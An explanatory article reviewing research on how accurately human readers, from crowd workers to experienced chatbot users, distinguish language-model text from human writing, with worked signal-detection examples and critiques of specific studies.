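# How well human reviewers detect text generated by language models, and why fluency ratings alone mislead

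## What are reviewers asked to judge, and how is their success scored?

Human detection of machine-generated text is the ability of readers to tell, without software, whether a person or a language model wrote a text. A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text, and it writes by predicting one piece after another; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Teachers marking essays and editors reading submissions make this judgement at work. Researchers study it in experiments based on the imitation game, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which an interrogator tries to tell a man from a woman by exchanging text with them, and a machine later takes the man's place. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot tell it from the woman. Modern studies call the people in the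 interrogator's role raters, annotators, evaluators or participants. Here, "reviewer" means any of them, whatever their training.

### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" gets a high probability and "purple" a very low one. A separate rule, called the decoding strategy, then chooses a token, and the program adds it to the text and repeats the process. Some strategies search for the most likely continuation, while others pick at random from the more likely tokens, so the same prompt can produce different text on each run. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) compares five decoding strategies.

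The probabilities come from training on very large amounts of existing writing, which brings the model's predictions closer to what the writers actually wrote next. Developers usually train the model further, for instance on people's preferences between answers, and many products let it search the web. The model still generates text one token at a time, picking each because it was probable given the text before it. A false statement that fits the style of the surrounding text can be quite probable, so smooth wording doesn't guarantee truth.

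### Authorship and truth are separate questions

People who call a text "fake" may mean that a machine wrote it, or that it is untrue. These are different complaints, and all four combinations occur:

| | What it says is true | What it says is false |
|---|---|---|
| **A person wrote it** | A reporter's accurate account of a council vote | A hoax that somebody made up |
| **A machine wrote it** | A model's accurate summary of the same vote | A model's account of a vote that never took place |

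A form with only two buttons, "real" and "fake", doesn't separate judgments about who wrote a text from judgments about whether it is true. A reviewer who marks an accurate machine-written summary as "fake" is right about its author but wrong about its content. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, object to such forms because a machine's paraphrase of a true story is not misinformation. Their study of news fragments includes every combination of human or machine origin and real or fake content. Reviewers answer on two separate sliders from 0 to 100, one from "certainly machine" to "certainly human" and the other from "certainly fake" to "certainly legitimate".

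The two questions also require different knowledge. Someone who knows the town council can spot the invented vote without knowing who or what wrote the story, while a reviewer familiar with language models may recognise the machine's style but not know whether the vote happened.

Fake text, defined broadly enough to cover all the research on it, is text passed off as something it is not, such as machine text presented as human writing or an altered document presented as the original. *Controllable Fake Document Infilling for Cyber Deception* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that makes altered documents. It blanks out important phrases in a real document and has a language model fill the gaps with plausible substitutes, so that a network intruder finds several versions and must work out which one to believe. The reviewer's job is to find the genuine version. Asking whether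 a human or a machine wrote a decoy would make little sense, because a person wrote most of its words.

### The task formats

In the simplest format, a reviewer reads one text and says whether a person or a machine wrote it, so the chance level is 50%. Many studies allow more graded answers. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, offered four: definitely human-written, possibly human-written, possibly machine-generated, and definitely machine-generated. They merged these into human and machine for scoring, which kept the chance level at 50% while preserving a record of how sure each reviewer felt. Other studies let people decline to choose. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), participants could answer "Not sure" about a teammate, and the analysis reports those answers without forcing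 them into either category. A score from such a study therefore describes only the cases in which participants chose human or machine.

Some studies ask reviewers to compare a pair of texts instead of judging one at a time. Zhao and colleagues showed reviewers a short story followed by two answers to it, one from a person and one from a model, and asked some of them to pick the human answer and others to pick the machine's. Chance is again 50%, but because reviewers know that exactly one answer is human, a general suspicion of machines or trust in people shouldn't affect their scores. A habit of picking whichever text comes first still can, so careful studies vary the order. Some studies use both formats with the same people. In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, each participant judged 96 single texts, half of them human, and after half of these texts also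 chose the human comment from a side-by-side pair.

Reviewers can also be asked to pick the genuine document from a set larger than a pair. Hu and colleagues gave them one genuine document among three fakes, which puts chance at 25%; with *m* candidates and one right answer, it is 1/*m*. An accuracy of 50% would therefore be no better than guessing on a pair but twice the guessing rate on a set of four. When a program makes decoys, a low score counts as success for the program, because the decoys are meant to fool reviewers.

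Reviewers may also have to find the sentence where a text switches from human to machine writing. *RoFT* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2020) presents an online game built around this task. The chance level depends on how many sentences the passage has, where the researchers tend to place the switch, and whether a guess that is one sentence late earns partial credit.

### Accuracy, and what it mixes together

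Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. When reviewers judge single texts, it combines their success at recognizing machine-generated texts with their success at recognizing human-written ones, so it helps to measure the two separately. The true positive rate is the share of machine-generated texts that reviewers correctly call machine-generated. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that they wrongly call machine-generated. Psychologists call these the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and computer scientists call the true positive rate recall.

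Two imaginary reviewers each read 100 texts, 50 written by people and 50 by a language model. Reviewer A catches 40 of the machine texts but also flags 20 of the human ones. Reviewer B catches 20 machine texts and flags no human ones.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine texts caught | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Human texts wrongly flagged | 20 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 40% |
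| False positive rate | 40% | 0% |
| Right answers in all | 40 + 30 = 70 | 20 + 50 = 70 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |

A and B are not interchangeable. A teacher who judged essays as A does would falsely accuse two in every five honest students, while one who judged as B does would accuse none of them but miss most of the machine-written essays.

Their equal accuracy also depends on the even mix of human and machine texts. Suppose each reviewer still judges the same share of each kind correctly, but only 10 texts in 100 come from a machine. A now gets 8 machine texts and 54 human texts right, for 62%, while B gets 4 and 90, for 94%. Of the 44 texts that A flags as machine-written, 36 are by people. If 90 texts in 100 come from a machine, A scores 78% and B scores 46%.

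An accuracy figure means little without knowing the proportion of human and machine texts. In the study by Loth and colleagues, about 98% of the fragments came from machines, because the study mainly aimed to compare models with one another. Participants did not know this, but anyone who always answered "machine" would have been right about authorship about 98% of the time. Loth and colleagues compare the average slider position for human and machine texts, which avoids this problem, but their average for human texts is less reliable than one from an even split because it rests on so few examples.

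### Separating discrimination from the tendency to answer "human"

The performance of a reviewer like A or B depends on how well they can tell the two kinds of text apart and how readily they say "machine". Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, such as hearing a tone against noise, measures the two separately. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains the reasoning and gives the formulas.

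Imagine that every text leaves the reviewer with an impression of how machine-like it is, somewhere on a single scale. Machine texts leave a stronger impression on average. Some of them seem quite human, though, and some human texts seem mechanical, so the two sets of impressions form overlapping bell curves. The reviewer picks a point on the scale, the criterion, and says "machine" to everything above it. A lower criterion catches more machine texts and also flags more human ones; a higher criterion does the reverse. Moving it does nothing to the curves themselves. The distance between their peaks, counted in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely a bell curve spreads), is called d-prime:

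d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate)

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left. z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who correctly flags 84% of machine texts and wrongly flags 16% of human ones therefore has a d′ of about 2. A reviewer who flags the same share of both has a d′ of 0, whether that share is 10% or 90%, because the reviewer is not telling the two apart.

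A companion measure, *c*, locates the criterion:

c = −½ × [z(true positive rate) + z(false positive rate)]

The bias measure *c* is 0 when the reviewer favours neither answer. *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) treats machine text as the signal, so a positive *c* means the reviewer leans towards "human" and a negative *c* means they lean towards "machine". The signs are reversed when human text is the signal, so it is worth checking which convention a study uses.

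For reviewer A, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(40%) is −0.25, which gives a d′ of 1.09. Reviewer B has no finite d′, since z(0%) is minus infinity. A common remedy, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* also adopts, is to add 0.5 to each count of "machine" answers and 1 to each total before calculating the rates. B's false positive rate then becomes 0.5/51, or about 1%, and the true positive rate 20.5/51, or about 40%. With the same correction for both reviewers, A has a d′ of 1.07 and a *c* of −0.29, and B has a d′ of 2.09 and a *c* of 1.29.

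By this measure, B is much better than A at telling human from generated text, but loses the advantage by answering "human" unless a text is obviously machine-written. With a neutral criterion, B's predicted accuracy on an even mix of the two would be about 85%. A is already close to neutral and would stay at about 70%. B should therefore flag more texts, while A needs to learn to distinguish them better.

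I would not lean too hard on the exact figure for B, however.

If B had wrongly flagged just one of the 50 human texts, d′ would have been 1.64. d′ is always this sensitive to small changes when a rate is near 0% or 100%, and the remedy is to give each reviewer more texts. The formula also assumes that both bell curves are normal and equally wide. If they aren't, d′ shifts with the criterion, and a plain yes/no task provides no way to check. Graded answers make a check possible because a four-point scale has three possible cut-offs, from a strict one that counts only "definitely machine" as a flag to a lenient one that counts everything except "definitely human". Each cut-off gives its own pair of rates to compare with the theory's predictions.

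The same theory predicts that a reviewer with A's d′ would pick correctly from about 78% of pairs, and one with B's from about 93%. A score of 70% on single texts and one of 78% on pairs may therefore reflect the same ability, so the gap alone is not evidence of progress.

A low d′ does not show why a reviewer fails. Zhao and colleagues distinguish two possibilities. The human and machine texts may be so alike that no reader could separate them, or they may differ in ways the reader misses or misreads. To find out which, they fit a statistical model to measurable features such as length, typing errors and punctuation, and check how well these alone predict the source. If the features predict the source and the reviewers do not, the reviewers are missing or misreading differences that exist.

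### Agreement between reviewers

Agreement is how far reviewers give the same answer on the same text. The raw percentage flatters them. Two people who each answer "human" nine times in ten, at random and without reading, will match on 82% of texts. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure, corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means reviewers always agree, 0 means they agree as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they agree less often than that. For ratings on a scale, researchers often use a version that penalises large differences more than small ones, so a 1 against a 3 counts as a worse mismatch than a 1 against a 2.

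Reviewers can agree closely and still be wrong. If all of them believe that machines cannot spell, they may agree perfectly on which texts are human and misjudge most of them. Low agreement suggests that the reviewers are using different clues or none at all.

### Ratings of quality

Many studies ask reviewers for their opinion of the text, either as well as or instead of a judgment about its origin. They usually use a Likert scale, a short ordered scale with a description for each point. Garces Arias and colleagues use five points, from "very poor" (the text is difficult to understand) to "excellent" (it needs no improvement). A 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 is not necessarily as large as the step from 1 to 2. Researchers often average these ratings because it is convenient, but a difference of 0.2 between two averages has no fixed meaning.

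Fluency is how grammatical and natural the wording is. Garces Arias and colleagues told their raters to look for obvious mistakes that a person would not typically make, and to treat simple English as no worse than complex English. Coherence is how well the statements fit together and stay on topic. "The bridge opened in 1932. Most cats dislike water." is fluent but incoherent. Neither scale measures factual accuracy. "Mozart was born in Vienna in 1756 and showed musical talent as a small child" is fluent and coherent, but Mozart was born in Salzburg.

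The required-expertise rating, part of the four-point questionnaire that Hu and colleagues gave their reviewers, comes closer. It records a reviewer's opinion of how much expertise someone would need to see that a text is fake. This matters to anyone making a decoy, because a fake that people without expertise can spot offers no protection.

Ratings like these can show developers what to fix. Low coherence beside high fluency points to a particular weakness, which a verdict of "machine" does not. Ratings are also quick to gather and let researchers compare systems without human-written text. Dugan and colleagues described Likert ratings of qualities such as fluency as standard practice in 2020. But researchers can't mark a fluency rating right or wrong, as they can a verdict of "human" or "machine", because it only reports the reviewer's impression. The required-expertise rating is even less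 direct, because it is a guess about what other readers would notice. To test that guess, researchers would have to give the text to experts and non-experts and count how many in each group recognize it as machine-written.

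## How often do ordinary readers tell machine text from human text?

Ordinary readers, who have no special practice in spotting machine text, are usually right 50% to 60% of the time on tasks where guessing would give 50%. They did better against the weaker models of 2019. A few recent results also fall outside that range. Readers of Hungarian stories were right 66% of the time, but in one experiment with pairs of short stories, readers were right only about 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

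### How scores fell between 2019 and 2023

*Judge the Judges* (Garbacea et al., 2019) tested whether readers could tell machine-written online product reviews from human ones. The machine reviews came from a dozen text generators, all tiny by current standards. Individual readers were right 66.6% of the time, and the majority verdict on each review was right 72.6% of the time.

A year later Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 in eight sizes and ran much the same test on each. For each model, about 80 people in the United States read news articles of roughly 200 words. Some articles came from a news site, and the model wrote the others from a real headline and subheading. Readers identified the source correctly 76% of the time with the smallest model, and accuracy tended to fall as the models grew. With the largest, which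 has 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), accuracy was 52%, with a margin of error from 49% to 54%.

A score that close to chance could mean that the articles were convincing, or that people were clicking through without reading. To rule out the second explanation, the researchers included a deliberately bad control model, a small one that was given no headline or examples and picked its words more randomly. Readers judged that model's articles correctly about 86% of the time, so they were paying enough attention to notice obvious nonsense, though this doesn't show that they read closely enough to catch a subtle error.

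Clark and colleagues extended the test to stories, news articles and recipes. They recruited 780 crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, and gave each of them five passages of one kind. The machine-written text came from GPT-2, a 2019 model, for half of the workers and from the largest GPT-3 for the other half. Overall accuracy was 57.9% with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3.

| | Stories | News | Recipes |
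|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, GPT-2 | 62% | 57% | 55% |
| Accuracy, GPT-3 | 48% | 51% | 50% |
| Machine texts caught, GPT-2 | 56% | 47% | 40% |
| Machine texts caught, GPT-3 | 36% | 37% | 34% |
| "Human" answers, GPT-2 | 55% | 60% | 65% |
| "Human" answers, GPT-3 | 62% | 66% | 66% |
| Agreement (alpha), GPT-2 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Agreement (alpha), GPT-3 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Results changed most for stories, where readers caught 56% of GPT-2's but only 36% of GPT-3's. The other figures imply that readers also wrongly flagged about 40% of the human stories in the GPT-3 group, slightly more than the share of machine stories they caught. Their suspicions had little to do with the actual source of the text, which is consistent with the near-zero agreement between readers.

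Readers' confidence barely changed between the two models, although their accuracy dropped by eight percentage points. In every condition, about half of the answers were "definitely human" or "definitely machine". Readers in the GPT-3 groups answered "human" about two thirds of the time, but people had written only half of the texts. Readers' comments suggest that most of them underestimated what a model could write.

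Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) found similar results for self-presentations, the short texts in which people introduce themselves online. Across six experiments using GPT-3-era models, the 4,600 participants were right 50–52% of the time, according to the literature review in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026).

### Broader tests in 2025 and 2026

In the best of the recent larger and more varied tests, readers did better than the 50% expected from guessing. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, collected 9,164 judgments from 214 people on 500 texts in ten genres, half of them written by humans, and kept 7,943 judgments after screening for quality. Readers were right about 59% of the time and leaned slightly towards answering "human". Chance can hardly explain a nine-point margin over that many judgments, and with 500 texts the result doesn't depend on a few odd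 examples.

The ability is still weak. For a reader who favors neither answer, 59% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 0.46, less than half that of the imaginary reviewer A. Accuracy also depended on the genre and on which model had written the text. Readers found structured, factual formats easier to identify than more complex genres. The abstract doesn't name the models, so the 59% is an average over an unspecified group.

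*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026, of which 21 tested text and the others images or voices. It concluded that people do not reliably beat chance. Of 24 accuracy estimates for text, only two had a confidence interval (the range of true values that would fit the data) entirely above 50%. This result depends heavily on how Ramos calculated the intervals. Most of the studies published only a pooled score, with no breakdown by person, so Ramos used the number of raters as the sample size, as though each rater had made a single judgment.

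Using the number of raters as the sample size gives small studies very wide intervals. Goodman and colleagues (2025) had two raters judge personal statements for a physical therapy programme, and the two were right 97% and 99% of the time. With a sample size of two, their interval runs from about 33% to 100%, so even they do not count as clearly better than chance. At 60% accuracy, a study would need 97 raters before its whole interval was above 50%, and 16 of the 21 text studies had 80 or fewer. There is a reason to be this cautious, since one person's judgments are not independent of each other, but the "two out of 24" result reflects the size of the studies more than the ability of the readers.

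Many of the raters in the review were also surgeons, lecturers or admissions staff. Among its studies of the general public, Froehnel and colleagues (2025) found that 151 online consumers were right about restaurant reviews 53.2% of the time. Tuomi and colleagues (2025) also used restaurant reviews, and around half of the 800 judgments made by their 80 participants were correct. Saucier and colleagues (2026) asked 565 students and other adults whether social media accounts belonged to bots or people, and the participants performed essentially at chance. The 66% mentioned above comes from Szabó and colleagues (2026), who had 576 adults read narrative texts in Hungarian. Part of the explanation may be that models write Hungarian less naturally than English, but this can't be checked from the review's table, which doesn't list the model used in any study.

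### Scores below chance

*Bot or not* (Sears and Weisberg, 2026), published in *Judgment and Decision Making*, describes two experiments in which 905 adults each read a pair of short stories on the same theme, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and tried to tell which was which. The preprint's abstract does not specify the version of ChatGPT. Readers were right about 52% of the time in one experiment and about 40% in the other, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. Some news coverage gave only the lower figure, including The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), which reported that four in ten participants identified the chatbot's stories.

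Sears and Weisberg correctly summarise both results as no better than chance, but 40% is unusually low for guessing. If the 905 participants were split about evenly between the experiments, 40% is more than four standard errors below 50%, which would almost never happen by chance. Readers in that experiment had noticed some difference between the stories and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers may help explain these mistakes. In it, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, with an author label that was sometimes false. On average, readers rated the ChatGPT stories as better written and more absorbing, but they also gave higher ratings to stories labeled as human. Someone who prefers the machine's story, and assumes that people write better stories than machines do, will pick the wrong one of a pair. Weisberg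 gives a similar explanation, that people underestimate the machine because they think creative writing needs emotional understanding and lived experience.

Poetry shows the same pattern. Porter and Machery (2024) gave 1,634 people ten poems each, five by a well-known poet and five that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in that poet's style. Readers were right 46.6% of the time, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* reports that they rated the machine's poems higher for rhythm and beauty. With more than 16,000 judgments, a score even three points below 50% is unlikely to be due to chance. Neither result shows that human and machine writing are the same, since readers would then have scored about 50%.

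I'd be more careful about extending the 40% to fiction in general. With only a handful of stories, one human story that reads stiffly can produce a score like that, and recruiting more readers wouldn't fix this.

### How new are the models?

Papers from 2026 often test much older models because recruiting readers and getting through peer review take time. The newest model named in any of these reader tests is ChatGPT 5, from August 2025, and that test was informal. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence (2025) posted eight stories of about 350 words each on a blog and asked visitors to rate each one and guess its author. Lawrence and three other professional writers wrote four of the stories, and the model wrote the other four, according to AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*. The 964 people who voted gave their highest rating to one of the model's stories. As a group, they were right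 about the authorship of three stories, wrong about three and undecided on two, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*.

Lawrence warned that the test was not scientifically rigorous, and eight stories are too few to say much about fantasy writing as a whole. They are also too few to identify a talented reader, because someone guessing at random would get six or more right about 14% of the time.

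For models released in 2026, there is better evidence on how well software detects their text than on how well people do. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can judge who wrote a text. In a collection of more than 36,000 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully machine-written ones and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English ones. The researchers also generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named the company behind 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Text from current models therefore still contains clues that an ordinary reader who scores 50% on such texts is missing, though some of them may be statistical patterns that no person would notice unaided.

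It is harder to say whether ordinary readers do worse against these models than against GPT-3. Readers already scored at chance on GPT-3 in most formats, so their accuracy can't fall much further unless they start to misread the clues, as they did with the short stories and poems. One question in Lancaster University's pilot project, *Turing text editions*, is whether more capable models change how accurately people judge short text conversations or only how confident they are.

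### A flat "no", and whether the data support it

Loth and colleagues conclude that people cannot tell machine-written news fragments from human-written ones. Their paper draws on 2,318 judgments from 1,054 participants, most of them European and university-educated. The machine fragments came from six models, all from 2024 or earlier: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 13B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. The last two are small enough to run on a good home computer. Participants rated authorship on a slider, and the average ratings for human and machine fragments differed by 0.04 standard deviations, a negligible difference.

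However, people wrote only about 2% of the fragments. If participants saw every fragment equally often, only about 46 of the 2,318 judgments concerned a human text, and the margin of error on that difference would be roughly ±0.29 standard deviations. A true difference near the top of that range would correspond to about 57% accuracy for an unbiased reader. So the data would rule out a strong ability to tell the texts apart, but not the modest ability many readers showed in other studies. The margin would be wider if the judgments of human text covered only a few different texts.

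Loth and colleagues' second argument is that no model's fragments stood out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average source rating for each of the six models fell between 0.44 and 0.55. But an average near the middle doesn't show that readers were unsure, since half could have been certain that a fragment was human and half certain that it was not. Nor does it show that readers failed to tell machine text from human text, because that depends on how they rated human text, and there is little evidence on that. The paper reports that the result also holds for the human fragments alone, but ratings of human text alone can't show whether readers distinguish it from machine text.

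Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports that each participant rated between 5 and 87 fragments, yet 1,054 people rating at least five each would have produced more than 5,000 judgments. The test statistic for the human–machine comparison is also too large for a difference of 0.04 with only 46 human judgments; a statistic that size would require several hundred. Participants may have seen the human fragments much more often than their 2% share of the collection suggests, which would make the comparison stronger than it looks. Until someone reconciles the numbers, the study is reasonable evidence that readers could not easily spot these models' news writing, but poor evidence that they could not spot it at all.

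### What pulls scores towards chance

Readers score low partly because models write well. Several common choices in how researchers run the tests also make the task even harder.

Short excerpts contain few clues. Clark and colleagues ended every passage with the first sentence that took it past 100 words, which removes most chances for a story to contradict itself or an article to become incoherent. In theory, longer texts should help, but only if readers know what to look for. If clues are spread evenly through a text and independent of each other, readers' sensitivity (d′) grows with the square root of the length, so a reader who scores 56% on 100 words would score about 63% on 500. When the GPT-3 researchers tested longer articles, averaging 569 words, accuracy against the largest model was still about 52%.

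Low pay may discourage careful reading. Clark's workers received $1.25 for judging five passages and explaining each answer, so those who relied on such tasks for income had a reason to hurry. Clark and colleagues threw out the work of 445 people across their experiments, nearly a fifth of the total, because their explanations were copied, vague or otherwise unusable. Careless answers that get past screening lower the score, but not by much. If a fifth of the participants answered at random and the rest were right 60% of the time, the overall score would be 58%. Random answering on that scale can't reduce a real skill to a score of 50%, but hurried reading by nearly everyone could.

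Most of these studies also gave readers no feedback, so someone with a mistaken idea of how machines write could apply it to every text without learning it was wrong. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) reports that readers who got no feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident. The steady confidence of Clark's readers is consistent with this finding, although a few practice rounds with answers raised accuracy only to about 55%.

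Readers' bias towards answering "human" lowers their accuracy less than its size suggests. Suppose an unbiased reader would score 59% on an even mix of human and machine texts. Under the usual signal detection assumptions, answering "human" two thirds of the time, as readers did with GPT-3, would lower that score to about 58%. It would lower a score of 80% to about 76%. The bias mostly changes which mistakes readers make, so it can't explain why Clark's readers scored 50% against GPT-3.

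Readers in most of these experiments could not question the author. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) compared people who questioned a chat partner with people who only read the transcript afterwards, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the models. The transcript readers, who could not ask questions to test a suspicion, were less accurate than the questioners and scored below chance overall.

In one respect, though, experiments make the task easier than it is in everyday life. They tell people that some of the texts come from a machine, while someone reading email or restaurant reviews usually gets no warning. Kober and colleagues (2026), a study in the review by Ramos, tested the effect of this warning. Women who knew beforehand that their conversation partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know. The study had only 21 participants, so the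 size of the gap is very uncertain.

Every figure here is an average over many people. A score of 55% could come from a group in which everyone does slightly better than chance, or from one in which most people guess and a few are nearly always right. In the short-story experiments, people who reported more expertise with AI did better, while those who knew more about fiction did not.

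## Which readers do better, and what do they notice?

The short-story result separates two kinds of expert. An experienced user of large language models (LLMs) often writes or edits with them and knows how they tend to write. A subject expert knows the field a text is about, and may or may not have used a chatbot. The best readers on record are experienced LLM users, a few of whom are right about 95% of the time. Lecturers, doctors and journal reviewers who judge texts from their own field mostly score between 50% and 60%, about the same as everybody else.

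### Five readers who were nearly always right

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested freelancers on 300 English non-fiction articles. Half came from eight American publications, including the New York Times and Scientific American, and averaged about 740 words. A language model wrote the other half, working each time from the title, subtitle, publication and approximate length of one of the published articles. The freelancers read the articles one at a time, without titles and in random order. They labelled each one human or AI, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the passages that had influenced their decision and explained it in a paragraph. Nobody told them which answers were wrong.

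The articles came in five batches of 60, with machine text from three 2024 models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In two batches, the researchers also disguised the machine text as human writing.

Of the nine people who read the first batch, four had never used a language model or had used one only for tasks other than writing. They caught 56.7% of the machine-generated articles and wrongly flagged 52.5% of the human ones, a d′ of about 0.1. The five who regularly used models for writing caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged 3.3%, a d′ of about 3.3. The inexperienced readers were almost as confident as the experienced ones, averaging 4.03 out of 5 compared with 4.39.

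Only the five experienced readers went on to the other batches. The table shows each reader's true positive rate, with the false positive rate in brackets, both as percentages.

| Source of machine text | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Reader 4 | Reader 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97 (3) | 97 (0) | 87 (7) | 90 (7) | 93 (0) | 100 (0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 (0) | 80 (30) | 100 (0) | 97 (13) | 93 (7) | 100 (0) |
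| GPT-4o, disguised | 100 (0) | 87 (10) | 93 (0) | 100 (10) | 93 (0) | 100 (0) |
| o1-pro | 97 (7) | 90 (10) | 17 (0) | 100 (0) | 93 (0) | 97 (0) |
| o1-pro, disguised | 90 (23) | 87 (10) | 0 (3) | 100 (0) | 93 (0) | 100 (0) |

The majority vote of the five readers was wrong on one of the 300 articles, an o1-pro piece about whether a new telescope might find a hidden planet. The majority flagged none of the 150 human-written articles as AI-generated, though with a sample of that size the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 2%.

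Disguising the articles made surprisingly little difference to detection. Without Reader 3, the average true positive rate was 95% on plain o1-pro articles and 92.5% on disguised ones. The readers still found the disguised batch harder, and gave the lowest possible confidence rating to 15% of their answers on it.

### What the five noticed, and what misled the others

Russell and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the experienced readers' explanations by the kinds of clue they mentioned. An explanation could mention several kinds, and the share for each kind includes explanations for wrong answers.

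| Clue | Share of explanations | What readers took as a sign of a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53% | Overuse of words such as "crucial", "vibrant" and "testament" |
| Sentence structure | 36% | "Not only … but also", and lists of exactly three items |
| Grammar and punctuation | 25% | No mistakes at all |
| Originality | 24% | Safe, predictable writing without humour or surprises |
| Quotations | 22% | Everyone quoted sounds alike, and sounds like the article |
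| Clarity | 20% | Too much explanation, or irrelevant detail |
| Formatting | 15% | Very regular headings, lists and paragraph lengths |
| Conclusions | 13% | A tidy, optimistic summary |
| Formality | 12% | Few contractions, little slang |
| Names and titles | 12% | The same invented names, with a "Dr." before each |
| Tone | 9% | Always neutral or positive |
| Facts | 7% | Errors or invented details |

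Facts come last in this table. One reader noticed that an article gave "quad axel" as another name for a backflip, but readers rarely caught such errors, and the researchers did not check the articles for accuracy. Because these readers relied on style, their scores don't measure how often they would notice that a smoothly written article was false.

The inexperienced readers looked at many of the same features but drew the wrong conclusions. They took any fancy or unusual word as a sign of AI, whereas the experienced readers knew which words models overuse. The inexperienced readers also expected people to make fewer errors than machines, but the human articles contained more. They attributed neutral writing to AI too, and so mistook many human articles for AI, because most newspapers ask their reporters to write neutrally.

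Even the experienced readers each relied on somewhat different cues. About two thirds of the GPT-4o and Claude articles included somebody called Emily or Sarah, but only Reader 1 noticed. Reader 4 paid attention to how an article flowed and whether its details were specific, and Reader 5 to whether the quotations sounded like speech. When the experienced readers wrongly flagged a human article as AI-generated, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because a journalist had used a word such as "delve" or "crucial".

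Lists of telltale words also seem to become less useful with newer models. Among explanations for correct verdicts, about 70% mentioned vocabulary for GPT-4o and 57% for o1-pro. With o1-pro, readers relied more on signs of a human writer. For instance, they pointed out that journalists repeat the plain verb "says", while a model varies it with "notes" and "explains".

Shoppers who suspect that a machine wrote a book sometimes rely on evidence other than its style. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. Some reviewers reported authors who did not seem to exist, or chatbot replies pasted into the text. Others used "AI-generated" simply as an insult for shallow or formulaic writing. Nobody knows who really wrote the books, so the reviews can't show how often the reviewers were right.

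### How much can five readers prove?

Russell and colleagues chose their readers partly by their scores on the first batch, which limits what that batch can show. They began with five people of mixed backgrounds, of whom four scored near chance. The fifth, who edited chatbot text every day, got 58 of 60 right. They then recruited ten more freelancers with a similar background to the fifth reader's. These were professional writers or editors who often used language models and had edited machine text. The ten took a trial of five articles that had fooled at least three of the original readers. Five of them passed by getting at least four right, and went on to read the rest of the batch. Russell and colleagues kept the four who scored at least 54 out of 60.

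The study excluded anyone who scored below 90% on the first batch, so those four were certain to have high scores on it. The later batches are a fairer test. On those, the five readers averaged a true positive rate of 85.5% and a false positive rate of 6.2%, which is about 90% accuracy on an even mix of human and generated text. Untrained readers score far lower.

Six of the ten recruits regularly used language models for writing but failed the trial, so such experience doesn't guarantee skill at detecting generated text. The trial was a crude test, though, because it used the hardest articles and someone guessing would have passed 19% of the time. Failing it therefore proves little about any one person.

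Three of the other four readers also worked with words: a writer, a transcriber who did some editing, and a tutor who wrote advertising copy. The fourth used chatbots every day for a job in finance and operations. In this group, neither working with text nor using a chatbot daily was enough by itself. Four people are too few to settle the point, but the pattern fits the researchers' view that writing and editing with a model is what helps.

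Reader 3 is the strongest reason for caution, because one new model was enough to turn an excellent detector into one who called nearly everything human. This reader caught between 87% and 100% of the machine articles in the first three batches, then 5 out of 30 from o1-pro and none of the disguised ones. Reader 3's explanations took contractions, slang and words such as "just" and "actually" as signs of a person, which failed with o1-pro because it used contractions and colloquial phrases freely. Reader 3 mentioned formality in none of the explanations for the two batches before o1-pro, but in two thirds of those for the plain o1-pro batch.

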